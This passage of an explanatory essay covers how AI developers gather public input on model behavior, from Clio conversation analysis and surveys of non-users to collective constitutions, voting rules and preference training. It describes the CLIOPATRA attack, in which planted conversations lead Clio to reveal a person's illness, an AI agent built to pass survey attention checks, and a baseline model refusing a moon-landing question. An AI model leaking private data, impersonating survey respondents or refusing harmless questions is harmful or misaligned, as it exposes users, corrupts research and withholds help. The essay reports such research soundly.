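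A deliberate attack was much more successful. Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026), in *CLIOPATRA*, built a local copy of Clio and gave it invented medical chats mixed with real ones from WildChat. Their simulated attacker knew a person's age, gender and one symptom, and planted conversations designed to make Clio reveal the person's illness. This worked for up to 65% of the targeted chats, and the automated privacy check missed major leaks. The attack worked on fewer chats when the dataset was large.

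Kairouz also worked on Urania, so he has a professional interest in formal guarantees. The experiment still shows that several imperfect safeguards can fail together. Anthropic acknowledged the general risk but questioned how practical the attack was.

In August 2026 Anthropic published the results of an audit by privacy researchers at Imperial College London. The researchers had two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credits to identify people from group descriptions that Anthropic was about to release. They identified nobody, though they linked one group to a popular open-source project.

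The audit doesn't settle the dispute, because the auditors worked from finished descriptions and did not plant conversations. Anthropic considers planting impractical, since an outsider wouldn't know a study's questions or dates in advance and random sampling would pick few of the planted chats. Annamalai and colleagues answer that outside researchers, or people they know, could know the questions and dates. The danger to an ordinary user is probably small now, but it could grow if the attack becomes easier.

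### Minorities below the minimum

Rules that set a minimum group size to protect small groups can also hide problems that affect them. Suppose a developer samples 250,000 conversations, of which 250 (0.1%) are in Amharic. If 10% of the Amharic conversations show the same fault, a minimum of 50 would keep those 25 examples from appearing as a group, and the developer could miss the fault entirely.

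Anthropic merges some groups that fall below its minimum sizes, which keeps their conversations in the data but can combine unrelated activities under one label. It also plans to raise those minimums substantially because of the audit. Higher minimums improve privacy but will hide more minorities unless the samples also grow.

A better solution is to sample small languages separately and reweight any overall results. In a sample of 5,000 Amharic conversations, the same fault would appear about 500 times, enough to meet even a minimum of 200. If only 30 people use the chatbot in a language, the developer can't describe them as a group in much detail and still protect their privacy, so it should ask for their views directly.

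Clio finds only patterns that many conversations share, so studying rare harms requires a different method. Sharma and colleagues used a classifier to narrow their 1.5 million Claude conversations to 110,233 that might involve disempowerment, then examined those more closely. A classifier can count rare problems, but researchers must first decide which problems to look for.

### Consent and outside checks

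Silent users haven't agreed to represent other users. In the survey on privacy norms, respondents considered sharing chatbot data much less appropriate when users had not been told it was being collected. Anthropic relies on its privacy policy for this kind of analysis and does not ask users about each study. Asking everyone to opt in would respect their wishes better, but it would make the sample self-selected again. Clear notice and an easy way to refuse would be a reasonable compromise, especially if the developer published how many people refused.

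Outsiders also need a way to check the results. In spring 2026, three research teams, from Stanford, Oxford and the AI evaluation organization METR, ran their own studies through Clio. According to Anthropic, each study covered about 250,000 conversations, and the researchers were free to publish findings even if they embarrassed the company. But the researchers never saw the conversations, and Anthropic altered or removed a small share of the groups of conversations before handing over the results, mainly to avoid revealing ways around its safeguards.

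The researchers first tested their questions on WildChat, where they could read the chats. Some questions that worked there gave misleading categories on Claude's traffic, because WildChat contains more casual and creative use. Anthropic's staff removed all the answers to one of Oxford's questions because they suspected that its wording had misled Claude. An outside researcher without access to the chats would struggle to catch such a mistake.

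Users can provide more independent evidence by donating their own records. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella studied 202,590 conversations from the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Compared with OpenAI's global averages, these people asked for information and writing help more often and technical help less often. Donors choose to take part, so the difference may reflect who volunteered as well as where they live. But other researchers can reanalyze the donated conversations, and they can't reanalyze OpenAI's.

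### What conversations can and cannot reveal

Topics are the easiest thing to learn from conversations. Repeated requests can show where a model struggles, but they don't always mean it failed. The Stanford group found that friction was common in Claude conversations and often useful, because people clarified what they wanted as they went.

Abandonment is harder to interpret. A chat that stops after a correct answer can look the same as one that stops because the user gave up. The developer could check whether the user soon asked the same question again or stopped coming back, but still wouldn't know whether the user had found the answer elsewhere.

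Software can also look for signs of distress, but the cause is often unclear. In the Oxford group's early results, users pushed back more in conversations where Claude refused or disagreed. Refusals may have annoyed them, or people who were already argumentative may have made more requests that Claude refused.

A conversation doesn't show whether the user would have preferred a different reply, so developers have to ask. OpenAI's study of emotional use linked heavy voice users' survey answers to automated labels for their conversations, and Anthropic says it may combine interview answers with summaries of how the interviewee uses Claude. Both approaches work only for users who agree to answer questions.

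Conversation data is least useful for learning why people stay away. If someone tries a chatbot once in Amharic, gets a poor answer and never returns, researchers have only that one conversation to analyze. If a friend hears about the poor answer and decides not to try the chatbot, they have no record of that decision.

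## Surveying silent users and people who do not use AI

Someone who tried a chatbot once in Amharic and gave up won't come back to explain why, so the developer has to find them and ask. Pollsters have long experience reaching people who never volunteer an opinion, and most of their methods work here. These surveys are harder than ordinary polls because many non-users are also offline, and they may never have seen the product they are asked about.

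### Drawing the sample

A survey starts with a list that covers the target population. To survey silent users, the developer can draw accounts at random from its own records. To survey all adults, pollsters in some countries use a file of postal addresses. Where no such file exists, they can pick districts at random, then streets, then households, then one adult in each household.

The number of answers they need depends on the margin of error they will accept:

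n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / e²

Here e is the margin of error, p is the share of people who hold an opinion, and 1.96 is the usual multiplier for 95% confidence. Pollsters set p at 50%, which gives the largest n. For a margin of 3 percentage points, n is 0.9604 / 0.0009, or about 1,070 randomly chosen respondents. The formula doesn't include population size, so the same number is enough for any large country.

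A survey of 1,070 people can produce a national figure with a 3-point margin of error, but its estimates for smaller groups are less precise. If 30% of respondents are non-users, the survey contains about 320 of them, and the margin for non-users alone is 5.5 points. A developer that wants a 3-point margin in each of ten languages needs 10,700 people. It can interview extra non-users or extra speakers of small languages, then weight them down to their true share when it calculates the overall result.

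Surveys need careful translation, especially of sample replies. Korean speakers who are shown a translation of an English reply are judging the translator's Korean rather than the model's, so the developer should have the model write the reply in Korean.

About a quarter of the world's people are offline, so online surveys usually miss them. Interviewers can phone or visit these people, and a survey panel can lend them tablets, as Ipsos does.

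Choosing people at random for a survey doesn't guarantee that those who respond are a random sample. Pew Research Center recruits its American panel from random addresses, but only about 3% of the people it tries to reach end up answering. Small payments, repeated contact and a choice of phone, post or web all help raise response rates. Researchers can also choose at random who gets reminders, to test whether reluctant people think differently.

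### Probability panels and opt-in panels

To ask one question about a model's tone, developers usually rent a survey panel rather than send interviewers door to door. The panel may be a probability panel, whose members a pollster chose at random, or an **opt-in panel**, whose members signed themselves up.

| | Probability panel | Opt-in panel |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | High, because someone has to recruit by post or in person | Low: 1,070 people paid £9 an hour for 15 minutes earn about £2,400 in total |
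| Speed | Usually days to weeks | Often hours to days |
| People without internet | Can take part if the panel equips or phones them | Almost always missing |
| Average error in Pew's test | 2.6 points | 5.8 points |

The last row comes from Pew's *Comparing Two Types of Online Survey Samples* (2023), which compared three opt-in and three probability-based American panels against official statistics and other high-quality benchmarks. The opt-in panels were least accurate for young and Hispanic adults.

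Companies that run opt-in surveys try to correct for self-selection with quotas. They accept people until the sample has the right numbers of women, over-65s, Southerners and so on. But quotas balance only the characteristics they are set for, and AI use is seldom one of them. People who fill in online forms for money are probably more comfortable with software than other people of the same age and sex.

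Suppose 40% of a country's adults never use a chatbot. Among these non-users, 20% would accept a letter from their doctor that AI had drafted, compared with 60% of users, so the true acceptance rate is 44%. If an opt-in sample matches the population on age, sex and region but only 15% of its members are non-users, the estimate would be 54%. A quota for AI use would bring the estimate back to 44%, but only if non-users on the panel would give the same answers as non-users in general. They may not, because the panel doesn't include people who have never owned a computer.

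### Answers that people did not write

Respondents on opt-in panels also give false answers. In a 2022 Pew experiment, 12% of opt-in respondents under 30 said they were licensed to operate a nuclear submarine. Survey companies try to catch careless respondents with attention checks, such as an instruction to pick the third option. *Apertus* (2025), a paper on a Swiss language model, describes a survey of Swiss residents in which about 12% failed a basic attention check.

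AI makes these checks much less useful. Westwood (2025), in *The potential existential threat of large language models to online survey research*, built an AI agent that posed as a respondent and passed 99.8% of attention checks. Surveys of non-users are especially vulnerable, because anyone who has a chatbot fill in the form uses AI. If 100 genuine non-users take a survey and another 50 people falsely claim to be non-users to qualify for the payment, a third of the sample will be AI users.

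Probability panels are harder to cheat because people can't join uninvited or open multiple accounts, but an invited member can still paste a question into a chatbot. Phone and face-to-face interviews are the safest option. A developer that can't afford them for everyone could phone a random sample of its online respondents and ask the same questions again.

### Questions for people who have never used a chatbot

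People who have never used ChatGPT can judge a concrete case more easily than they can answer an abstract question such as "Should the model be less sycophantic?" For example, suppose a man asks a chatbot whether his mother can take ibuprofen with her blood-pressure tablets. The chatbot could say yes, tell him to ask a pharmacist, or ask which tablets she takes. The interviewer can read all three replies aloud and ask respondents which one they would want the man to get if they were his mother.

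*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026), from a team at the University of California, Berkeley, used a similar approach for political questions. Participants, who did not need to know how to use a chatbot, evaluated hypothetical replies and gave their own position on the topic. The researchers could then estimate how many people on each side approved of a reply.

Broad principles are easier to write and much less informative. The Apertus developers wrote an 11-article charter and asked Swiss residents whether they agreed with it. One article was about supporting fair and constructive group decisions. Hardly anyone will object to that article, but it doesn't settle what the model should do when fairness to one person makes a decision worse for the group.

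Respondents also need a way to say they have no opinion. George Bishop and colleagues found in 1980 that about a third of the people they surveyed in and around Cincinnati gave an opinion on a "Public Affairs Act" that did not exist. Questions about an unfamiliar technology can draw the same kind of answer. The survey should also offer "It depends" as an answer, with space to explain what it depends on.

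People need time to think about some questions. A developer can survey them once, give them balanced information and a chance to discuss it, then survey them again. It should report both results, because people who have spent an afternoon discussing medical chatbots no longer represent people who haven't. The first result is a better guide to how the public would react to a change made now, and the second to what the public might accept after thinking about it.

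AI interviewers make it cheaper to ask open questions. The interviewer in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026) asks about one thing at a time, never requests percentages, and ends by promising to represent the participant. But a survey of non-users should include people who avoid chatbots on principle, and they may refuse to be interviewed by one.

The survey should ask people why they don't use AI. They may have no internet connection, no use for a chatbot, an employer who forbids it, a bad first experience, or a moral objection. These reasons call for different responses. Improving a model's Amharic would help someone who gave up because it handled the language badly, but it wouldn't address a moral objection. The survey also needs to define "non-user", since some people have a grandchild type their questions and others read AI summaries in search results without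 thinking of them as AI.

### Non-users who live with other people's use

A national sample includes few of the people affected by a particular use of AI. If teachers are 2% of adults, a random sample of 1,070 adults will include about 21 of them. A developer deciding how its model should handle school essays would do better to choose schools at random, then teachers, parents and pupils within them. For a tool that writes clinical notes, it could choose clinics at random and survey their patients, including those who have never used AI.

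Surveys of people who do not use AI also need different questions. A patient can say whether she knew her doctor was using an AI tool and whether the notes about her were right, but not whether the tool saves time.

### The alignment assembly of June 2023

The three exercises most closely tied to model behavior each involved about 1,000 people. The Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that organizes public input on technology, ran one with OpenAI and another with Anthropic, and OpenAI ran the third itself.

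| Exercise | Participants | Task | Could non-users take part? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment assembly, June 2023 | 1,000 American adults | Choose between pairs of concerns about AI and add new ones | Apparently, as the organizers describe no test of AI use |
| Collective Constitutional AI, 2023 | 1,002 American adults | Vote on rules for a chatbot and add new ones | Yes, if they had read about or discussed generative AI |
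| Collective alignment, 2025 | About 1,000 people in 19 countries | Rank four replies to each of 5 to 20 prompts | Unclear, though participants varied in how much they used AI |

In the Collective Intelligence Project's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023), the highest-ranked concern was that people should understand AI systems and not rely too heavily on something they don't understand. The need for regulation ranked second. A statement in favor of removing the rules and letting AI "run wild" ranked last.

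The organizers wrote 92 of the 136 statements and participants added the other 44, but all of the top five came from participants. If all the statements had been equally popular, the chance of this would have been about 0.3%. Participants' statements may have received fewer votes, which would make their scores noisier, but a questionnaire with only the organizers' statements would still have missed the most popular wording of every leading concern.

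Moderators removed statements that nobody could act on, including one that humankind should not be dabbling in AI "AT ALL". That makes sense for choosing safety tests, but it means the results can't show how many people held the view most likely to keep someone from using AI.

People aged 75 and over made up 4.1% of the Collective Intelligence Project's sample but are roughly 9% of American adults, a representation ratio of about 0.45, although the project says its sample matched census statistics. This age group is also among the least likely to use a chatbot.

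OpenAI had agreed to consider the results and respond. It sent the poll to some ChatGPT users, met with six participants, and agreed that overreliance needed better tests, but it didn't name any change to a model.

### Collective Constitutional AI

Anthropic went further and trained a model on the public's answers. Its usual method, Constitutional AI, trains a model to follow a written list of principles called a constitution. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked Americans to write one.

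Participants voted "agree", "disagree" or "pass / unsure" on other people's statements, and could add their own after 30 votes. They submitted 1,127 statements, and 275 remained after moderation. Software then split the participants into two groups by how they had voted, one nearly twice as large as the other, and scored each statement:

group-aware consensus = share of group A who agree × share of group B who agree

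If 95% of the larger group and 40% of the smaller one support a rule, about three-quarters of all participants support it, but it scores 0.38. The cut-off was about 0.72. A rule with equal support in both groups would need 85% in each to reach it.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) calls this "a kind of rule by the majority", but that understates the smaller group's power to block almost anything. A minority gets this protection only if it votes differently enough for the software to identify it as a separate group. Deaf people probably agree with everyone else about most chatbot rules, so they would never form a group of their own. A principle on accessibility for people with disabilities passed because both groups liked it.

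Huang and colleagues chose the cut-off largely for practical rather than democratic reasons. They wanted the public constitution to contain 95 ideas, the same number as Anthropic's, which made training less risky and the two models easier to compare.

About half of the concepts in the two constitutions overlapped. The public's version put more weight on objectivity and accessibility, and more often described what the model should do than what it should avoid. Anthropic trained one model on each, keeping everything else the same. The public model showed less bias in all nine categories of a test for social stereotypes and did about as well as the other model on mathematics and general knowledge. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained why scientists accept that the landing was real, while the other model refused to answer.

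The public model's answers to political survey questions resembled Americans' answers slightly less than the other model's did, by 2 to 3 points for every group from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues think this is because the public model declined to give opinions more often. The participants had asked for impartiality, so a model that echoed their politics would have followed their wishes less closely. But the researchers had no direct test of how closely either model followed its constitution.

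The experiment had a small effect on Anthropic's products. In the model card for Claude 3, released in March 2024, the company credited this research for a new principle on disability rights.

The study's weak point is how it selected participants. After a pilot produced poor data, the researchers screened out people who had never read about generative AI or discussed it with family or friends. They assumed that this would cause little bias, because 58% of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT by March 2023. That figure suggests that 42% had not, and although some of them would have passed the screen by the time of the study, many may not have. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Alignment Assemblies* page describes the participants as "a thousand representative Americans", but the sample included only people who already knew about generative AI.

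### OpenAI's collective alignment study

In February 2025, OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* mentioned pilot studies with around 1,000 people. The company published the full exercise in August. According to OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), participants ranked replies to sensitive prompts and explained their choices, in their own language if they preferred. OpenAI used its models to write the prompts and replies, and designed most of the replies to reflect different opinions on how best to answer.

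OpenAI then had GPT-5 Thinking rank the same replies by applying the Model Spec. On average, people agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. Most of the disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80% agreement may be weak evidence about the Spec. GPT-5 Thinking had already learned from data on human preferences, as OpenAI acknowledges, so it might have ranked the replies much as people did without reading the Spec. OpenAI could test this by running the same model without the Spec and checking whether agreement stays near 80%.

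Average agreement also hides differences between people. In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) turned the participants' comments into scoring criteria and tested them on new replies. The scores matched the crowd's combined ranking about 75% of the time, but matched an individual's choice only slightly more than 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

OpenAI had both a researcher and an automated system turn rankings into proposed changes. The researcher noticed from one conversation that participants would want the model to recognize indirect signs of suicidal intent. The automated system missed this, though it could process far more answers.

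| Proposal | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Make clear that political content for a broad audience is allowed, whatever the party or politician | Adopted | It clarified an existing rule |
| Allow more political content tailored to particular people | Declined | It could allow political targeting of individuals on a large scale |
| Allow erotica for consenting adults | Deferred | OpenAI already intended this, but needed more research and product work |

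The details come from OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a consultancy's summary of the study. Two months later, OpenAI's chief executive announced that ChatGPT would soon produce erotica for verified adults (Nolan, *Sam Altman wants to ‘treat adults like adults’*, 2025). There's no sign that the survey caused this, since the company already intended to do it.

### Larger and more international samples

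Other projects cover more people or places. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) had 1,500 people from 75 countries talk to 21 language models and rate the replies. People who had never used a chatbot could join, but they had to use one to take part.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) describes Meta's Community Alignment dataset, which contains almost 200,000 comparisons by people in five countries. The paper also reports a survey of 15,000 people, whose preferences varied more than the replies of 21 leading models did. If all the replies on offer are alike, people with different tastes will choose the same one, and a survey will show more agreement than there is. OpenAI sensibly guarded against this by writing replies from opposing viewpoints.

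The Collective Intelligence Project surveys roughly 1,000 people from dozens of countries in each round of its Global Dialogues. Most of the questions are about attitudes to AI, so the results are more useful for tracking opinion over time than for choosing between two AI replies.

Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* (2026) is by far the largest of these studies. An AI interviewer asked Claude users in 159 countries about their hopes and fears. Non-users could not take part, and the study also missed users who ignored the invitation. The interviews provide many reasons and examples, but the number of interviews doesn't make them a better estimate of what all Claude users think.

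### What the samples can stand for

OpenAI's study included over 1,000 people worldwide, but about a third lived in the United States, leaving an average of about 37 in each of the other 18 countries. Even a random sample of 37 has a margin of error of 16 percentage points, and these participants had chosen to take part. All of them could read English, so the study missed most of the people whom chatbots serve worst.

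In the data that Hitzig and colleagues published, an average of only about 17 people judged each prompt. One prompt asked about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, where probably few, if any, of the participants had lived. Some participants wanted the model to leave out moral and religious comment, and others wanted it to explain the Islamic context.

By combining prompts, OpenAI can still learn something about broad patterns, such as whether its participants want more caution on medical questions, but it can't learn what Kenyans want. Hitzig and colleagues warn that their data can't support strong claims about people in general.

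OpenAI also chose the topics. The prompts covered parts of the Model Spec that it considered open to different opinions, such as fairness, empathy and political persuasion. A participant whose main complaint was the message limit for free users could not raise it. In the 2023 assembly, people could add their own concerns, and the five top-ranked concerns were all ones that participants had added.

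### When the developer declines

OpenAI decides which of the public's proposals to adopt, and says it is least likely to accept changes to its highest-level rules. It has good reason to be cautious, because participants ranked replies to individual prompts and did not necessarily consider wider effects on society. A participant could reasonably find one message tailored to one voter harmless, but a company has to consider the effect of ten million such messages. The voters who would receive them may also be non-users who had no say in the study. OpenAI notes that participants likewise assessed erotica without weighing children's safety or emotional dependence.

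It would be strange for 1,000 volunteers from an opt-in sample to bind a company with hundreds of millions of users. But since the study isn't binding, the company shouldn't claim too much for it. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) says that humanity should control how AI behavior is shaped, and OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* presents collective alignment as a way to help achieve this. A study in which OpenAI picks the prompts, interprets the answers and chooses the changes is a consultation, which informed the company but left it in control.

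The Collective Intelligence Project recommends tying public input to decisions through written agreements or independent oversight. A developer could promise in advance to publish every proposal, the number of people who supported it, and its reasons for accepting or rejecting it. OpenAI has done part of this by releasing its data and explaining its main rejections.

It did not show participants the final wording of its proposals, and acknowledges that its interpretation of what they meant may be wrong. A second round would have been feasible, because 685 of the original participants came back to rate new replies for Hitzig and colleagues.

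## Weighing numbers, strength of preference and stakes

Even if a developer surveyed every user and every affected non-user, and all of them answered honestly, it would still need a rule for combining their answers, because some people would want a change and others wouldn't.

Different rules can pick different winners from the same votes. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, give an example with 23 voters and three options, which could be three replies to one prompt:

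| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

A Borda count gives an option two points for each first choice and one for each second choice. C wins with 25 points, ahead of B with 24 and A with 20. Instant runoff eliminates C, which has the fewest first choices, and A then beats B by 12 to 11. A method called ranked pairs compares the options two at a time. Majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, and ranked pairs breaks this cycle by ignoring the narrowest result, A's one-vote lead over B, so B wins. The three methods pick different winners from the same sound data, so a better sample wouldn't settle which option should win.

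### A warmer tone for 1,000 people

In an invented example, a developer is deciding whether to change a chatbot's default tone to B, which is warmer and more approving. Of the chatbot's 1,000 users, 700 prefer B by 1 unit each, and 250 find it irritating and oppose it by 2 units each. The other 50 have had manic episodes and know that constant agreement can make them ill. B would harm them by 5 units each.

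| Rule | For B | Against B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headcount | 700 people | 300 people | B wins |
| Strength of preference | 700 × 1 = 700 | 250 × 2 + 50 × 5 = 750 | B loses |
| Strength of preference, with the 50 missing from the data | 700 | 250 × 2 = 500 | B wins |
| Limit on serious harm | Not counted | 50 people seriously harmed | B loses |

If the data miss just 11 of the 50 people, the total against B falls to 695 and B wins with 700. B would also win by 700 to 695 if the developer estimated the harm at 3.9 units per person instead of 5.

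### One person, one vote

In *Equality of Power and Fair Public Decision Making*, Immorlica, Plaut and Weyl note that political theorists widely see giving each person's opinion equal weight as the defining feature of democracy. The best defence of counting everyone's view equally is that people have equal worth. *Authority, Equality and Democracy* adds that wide support doesn't by itself make a majority's wishes right. On this view, equal political power is a matter of fairness, whether or not it produces good decisions.

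Headcount is also easy to carry out and check. The developer doesn't need to measure how strongly anyone feels, and people can't gain influence by stating their views more forcefully. It would be a big improvement on counting messages or visits.

The main objection is that a majority with little to gain can impose a large loss on a minority. In the example, 700 people get a slightly more pleasant chatbot and 50 become more likely to fall ill, yet the 700 easily win the vote.

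### Weighting by strength of preference

**Preference intensity** is how strongly a person prefers one behavior to another. The argument for counting it is that a headcount gives a mild preference the same weight as a desperate one. When most people hardly care, it seems reasonable to let the few who care a lot decide.

Strength of preference is hard to measure. If a developer asks for ratings from 0 to 10, people can exaggerate. Conitzer and colleagues describe three people rating a reply, two of whom honestly give it 6. The third thinks it deserves 3. An honest 3 would make the average 5, but a 0 would make it 4, which is closer to what this person wants.

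Using the median (the middle rating) removes this incentive, because the median stays at 6 whether the third person answers 3 or 0. But the median ignores strength of preference. In the tone example, the middle person is one of the 700 who slightly prefer B, so the median gives the same result as a headcount.

**Quadratic voting** discourages exaggeration. Everyone gets the same number of credits to spend across many decisions, and casting n votes on one decision takes n² credits. One vote takes 1 credit, two take 4 and five take 25. Each extra vote takes more credits than the last, so people should stop adding votes when the next one is no longer worth the credits. Someone who cares five times as much should end up casting about five times as many votes. If everyone in the example behaved this way, B would lose by 750 votes to 700.

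Quadratic voting works only if people have other decisions they want to save credits for, and if each person has one account. Someone with five accounts could cast five votes, one from each, for 5 credits instead of 25, so quadratic voting rewards the kind of fake accounts that people use for brigading.

A developer could instead measure willingness to pay, for instance by charging people to keep the old tone. Real payments discourage people from exaggerating how much they care, but willingness to pay reflects wealth as well as strength of preference, because $20 a month is trivial for some people and unaffordable for others.

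Immorlica and colleagues try to account for how strongly people hold their preferences while still treating people equally. They propose that each person should be able to impose an equal burden on the rest of society, instead of having an equal number of votes.

Strong feelings don't always reflect important interests, so even a perfect measure of intensity wouldn't reliably show how much is at stake. One user may be furious about emoji, while another calmly accepts medical advice that could injure them.

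### Weighting by stakes

**Stakes** are how much a person stands to gain or lose from the behavior, whether or not they say so. In *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010), Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue that power over a decision should be proportional to people's stakes in it. They define stakes by how well people's lives go, and say that feeling strongly about an issue isn't enough to justify extra power.

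Brighouse and Fleurbaey's best defence appeals to equal respect, the same value that supports equal votes. Equal respect supports equal power when people have roughly equal stakes, as in a general election. But when stakes are very unequal, equal votes put the people most affected under the control of people who barely care, which is hard to call respectful. They see individual rights as an extension of the same idea. For example, you alone decide what to believe because you have by far the most at stake.

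They also prove that if each person's vote on a pair of options is weighted by how much that person stands to gain or lose, the option with the greater total benefit wins. Their formula can give extra weight to people who are already badly off. They assume that everyone votes in their own interest.

That assumption is doubtful for a flattering chatbot. Suppose the 50 people in the example don't know that B could make them ill, and like it as much as the 700 do. B then wins by 750 to 250 on headcount and by 750 to 500 on stated intensity. Giving the 50 five votes each widens B's lead to 950 to 500, because they vote for the tone that harms them. To get back to the result of 750 to 700 against B, the developer would have to assess the harm directly and count it against B.

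The main objection to weighting by stakes is that someone has to decide what other people's stakes are, and here that is the company that wants to launch the product. It could, for example, count irritation as only half a unit. The total against B would then be 125 + 250 = 375, and B would win easily.

People who never use the chatbot can have stakes too. The **all-affected principle** holds that everyone affected by a decision should be able to influence it. Fung and Gray (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle*, report that the political scientist Robert Dahl thought it was probably the best general principle for deciding whom to include. But he also saw that it might give more say to people who pay more tax, and a friend in Latin America had told him, half seriously, that people there should vote in US elections.

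*Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* similarly argues that the principle is ambiguous about what counts as being affected, can exclude people as well as include them, and gives no clear reason for equal votes. Philosophers who accept weighted votes also disagree about the weights. Angell and Huseby compare several proposals in *The All Affected Principle*. One sets a person's weight separately for each decision, so someone affected by ten decisions has more total power than someone affected by one. Another gives everyone the same total voting power and lets them choose which decisions to use it on.

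A developer can't hold a vote among everyone who might receive an email its model wrote. Fung and Gray describe a weaker but more practical form of influence, in which decision makers have a duty to review how their choices affect people. Before changing how its model handles essay-writing, for example, the developer could interview teachers, and it could publish what it did about their concerns. This would give teachers much less power than a vote, but more than they have now.

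### A limit on serious harm

All of these rules allow enough small benefits to outweigh a serious harm. If 7,000 people mildly preferred B instead of 700, B would win on total benefit even with all 50 vulnerable people counted correctly, although each of those 50 would be just as ill. A limit on serious harm prevents this by rejecting any change that exceeds it, whatever the totals.

The limit must also apply to the current version. If the old tone were so cold that 60 people in crisis stopped asking for help, keeping it would also cause serious harm, and the developer would have to compare the two harms. The limit also needs a threshold for how likely the harm must be. Almost any change to a product with hundreds of millions of users will hurt somebody, so a ban on all risk would block almost every update, including those that make the model safer.

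The developer can often avoid the choice by changing B. It could keep the warmer tone for recipes and travel plans but train the model to stop agreeing when a user shows signs of mania. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes a similar approach, in which ChatGPT sends sensitive conversations to safer models. This protects only the people whose problems the software detects.

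### What preference training does with disagreement

A developer that trains a model on people's choices is using a rule to combine those choices, even if nobody deliberately selected the rule. In the standard method, a reward model learns to give higher scores to the replies people pick, usually with the same Bradley–Terry formula that Arena uses.

That formula does not account for differences in taste. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that when tastes differ, the learned scores rank replies in the same order as a Borda count, which here means the average share of people who prefer a reply to each alternative. The proof assumes unlimited data, randomly chosen pairs, and a reward model that can give each reply any score.

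With only two options, a Borda count is the same as headcount, so training on the tone example would favor B. With three or more, the results can be surprising. Suppose 60 people rank three replies X, Y, Z, and 40 people rank them Y, Z, X:

| Reply | Share who prefer it to each alternative | Borda count | Head-to-head wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 60% over Y, 60% over Z | 60% | 2 |
| Y | 40% over X, 100% over Z | 70% | 1 |
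| Z | 40% over X, 0% over Y | 20% | 0 |

Training would favor Y, although a majority prefers X to each of the others. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this among the known failures that preference training inherits from the Borda count. Choosing Y is still defensible, because nobody ranks it last and 40 people rank X last. Halpern, Micha and colleagues explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) that a Borda count favors broadly acceptable replies, and that critics think this gives bland replies an advantage over distinctive ones.

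Small technical choices can change the winner:

- Many developers replace the individual votes on each pair with the majority's choice before training. Halpern and colleagues point out that this ranks replies by their number of head-to-head wins, which would favor X.
- If the developer had never generated Z, which nobody ranks first, X would have beaten Y by 60 to 40. Adding near-copies of a reply can also change the scores.
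- The 60 people who prefer X could falsely claim to prefer Z to Y. Y's score would fall to 40%, and X would win.

Real reward models don't fully meet the assumptions of the Borda proof. They have to score millions of replies with a single set of parameters. Halpern and colleagues describe a simplified case in which such a model ranks one reply below another even though everyone prefers the first.

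Siththaranjan and colleagues also showed that training picks the reply with the highest average benefit if people's individual tastes vary around the average in the same way for every reply. It can fail to do so if one reply matters a great deal to a few people. Their example is a college admissions chatbot, most of whose users are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US program for low-income students. If 80% of users lose 1 unit of benefit from the information and 20% gain 20, the average gain is 3.2 units, but training teaches the chatbot to leave the information out.

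One proposed reward model predicts a range of scores for each reply instead of a single score. A wide range suggests that people disagree or were judging by different standards. Researchers tested this on data that mixed ratings for helpfulness with ratings for harmlessness. A standard reward model preferred the harmful reply to 25% of jailbreak prompts. When the researchers used the low end of each predicted range, one version of their model preferred the harmful reply to 13%, and its accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%. This resembles a limit on serious harm, because a good score by one standard can't make up for a terrible score by another. The test doesn't show that the method would protect a minority of users, since the disagreement came from two sets of instructions to raters.

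Conitzer and colleagues want developers to choose the voting rule openly. In one proposal, a jury ranks the replies to each prompt, and the developer combines the rankings using a stated rule before training starts. In another, a model predicts how people with different characteristics would rate each reply, and the developer combines the predictions for a simulated population that matches the real one. The jury would cost more than a single annotator, and the simulation would work only if characteristics such as age and country predicted people's tastes well. Their paper argues for research and doesn't test either proposal.

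Developers can use social choice theory, the study of how to combine people's preferences, to see what they give up with each rule, but they won't find a perfect one. In the 1950s Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining rankings of three or more options can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions unless it lets one person decide everything.

### How much benefit comparisons can lose

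Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated how badly training on comparisons can serve people on average. Their measure is

distortion = best achievable average benefit / average benefit that the method achieves

A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 2 means that people get half the benefit they could have had. Gölz and colleagues assume that each reply gives each person a benefit between 0 and 1, and that people usually but not always pick the reply that benefits them more. A number called β measures how reliably they do so. If β is 5, a person picks the better reply 99% of the time when the difference in benefit is 1, and 73% of the time when it is 0.2. The analysis covers one prompt at a time and allows unlimited comparisons.

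Even then, if each person compares only one pair, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β / 2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

which is about 2.5 when β is 5. To see why, suppose 20% of people get a benefit of 1 from reply A and nothing from the many alternatives. The other 80% get 0.1 from each alternative and nothing from A. The minority picks A 99% of the time. The majority cares so little that it picks A 38% of the time by chance. A therefore wins 0.2 × 99% + 0.8 × 38%, or about 50%, of its comparisons, and looks no different from the other replies. But its average benefit is 0.2, while theirs is 0.08.

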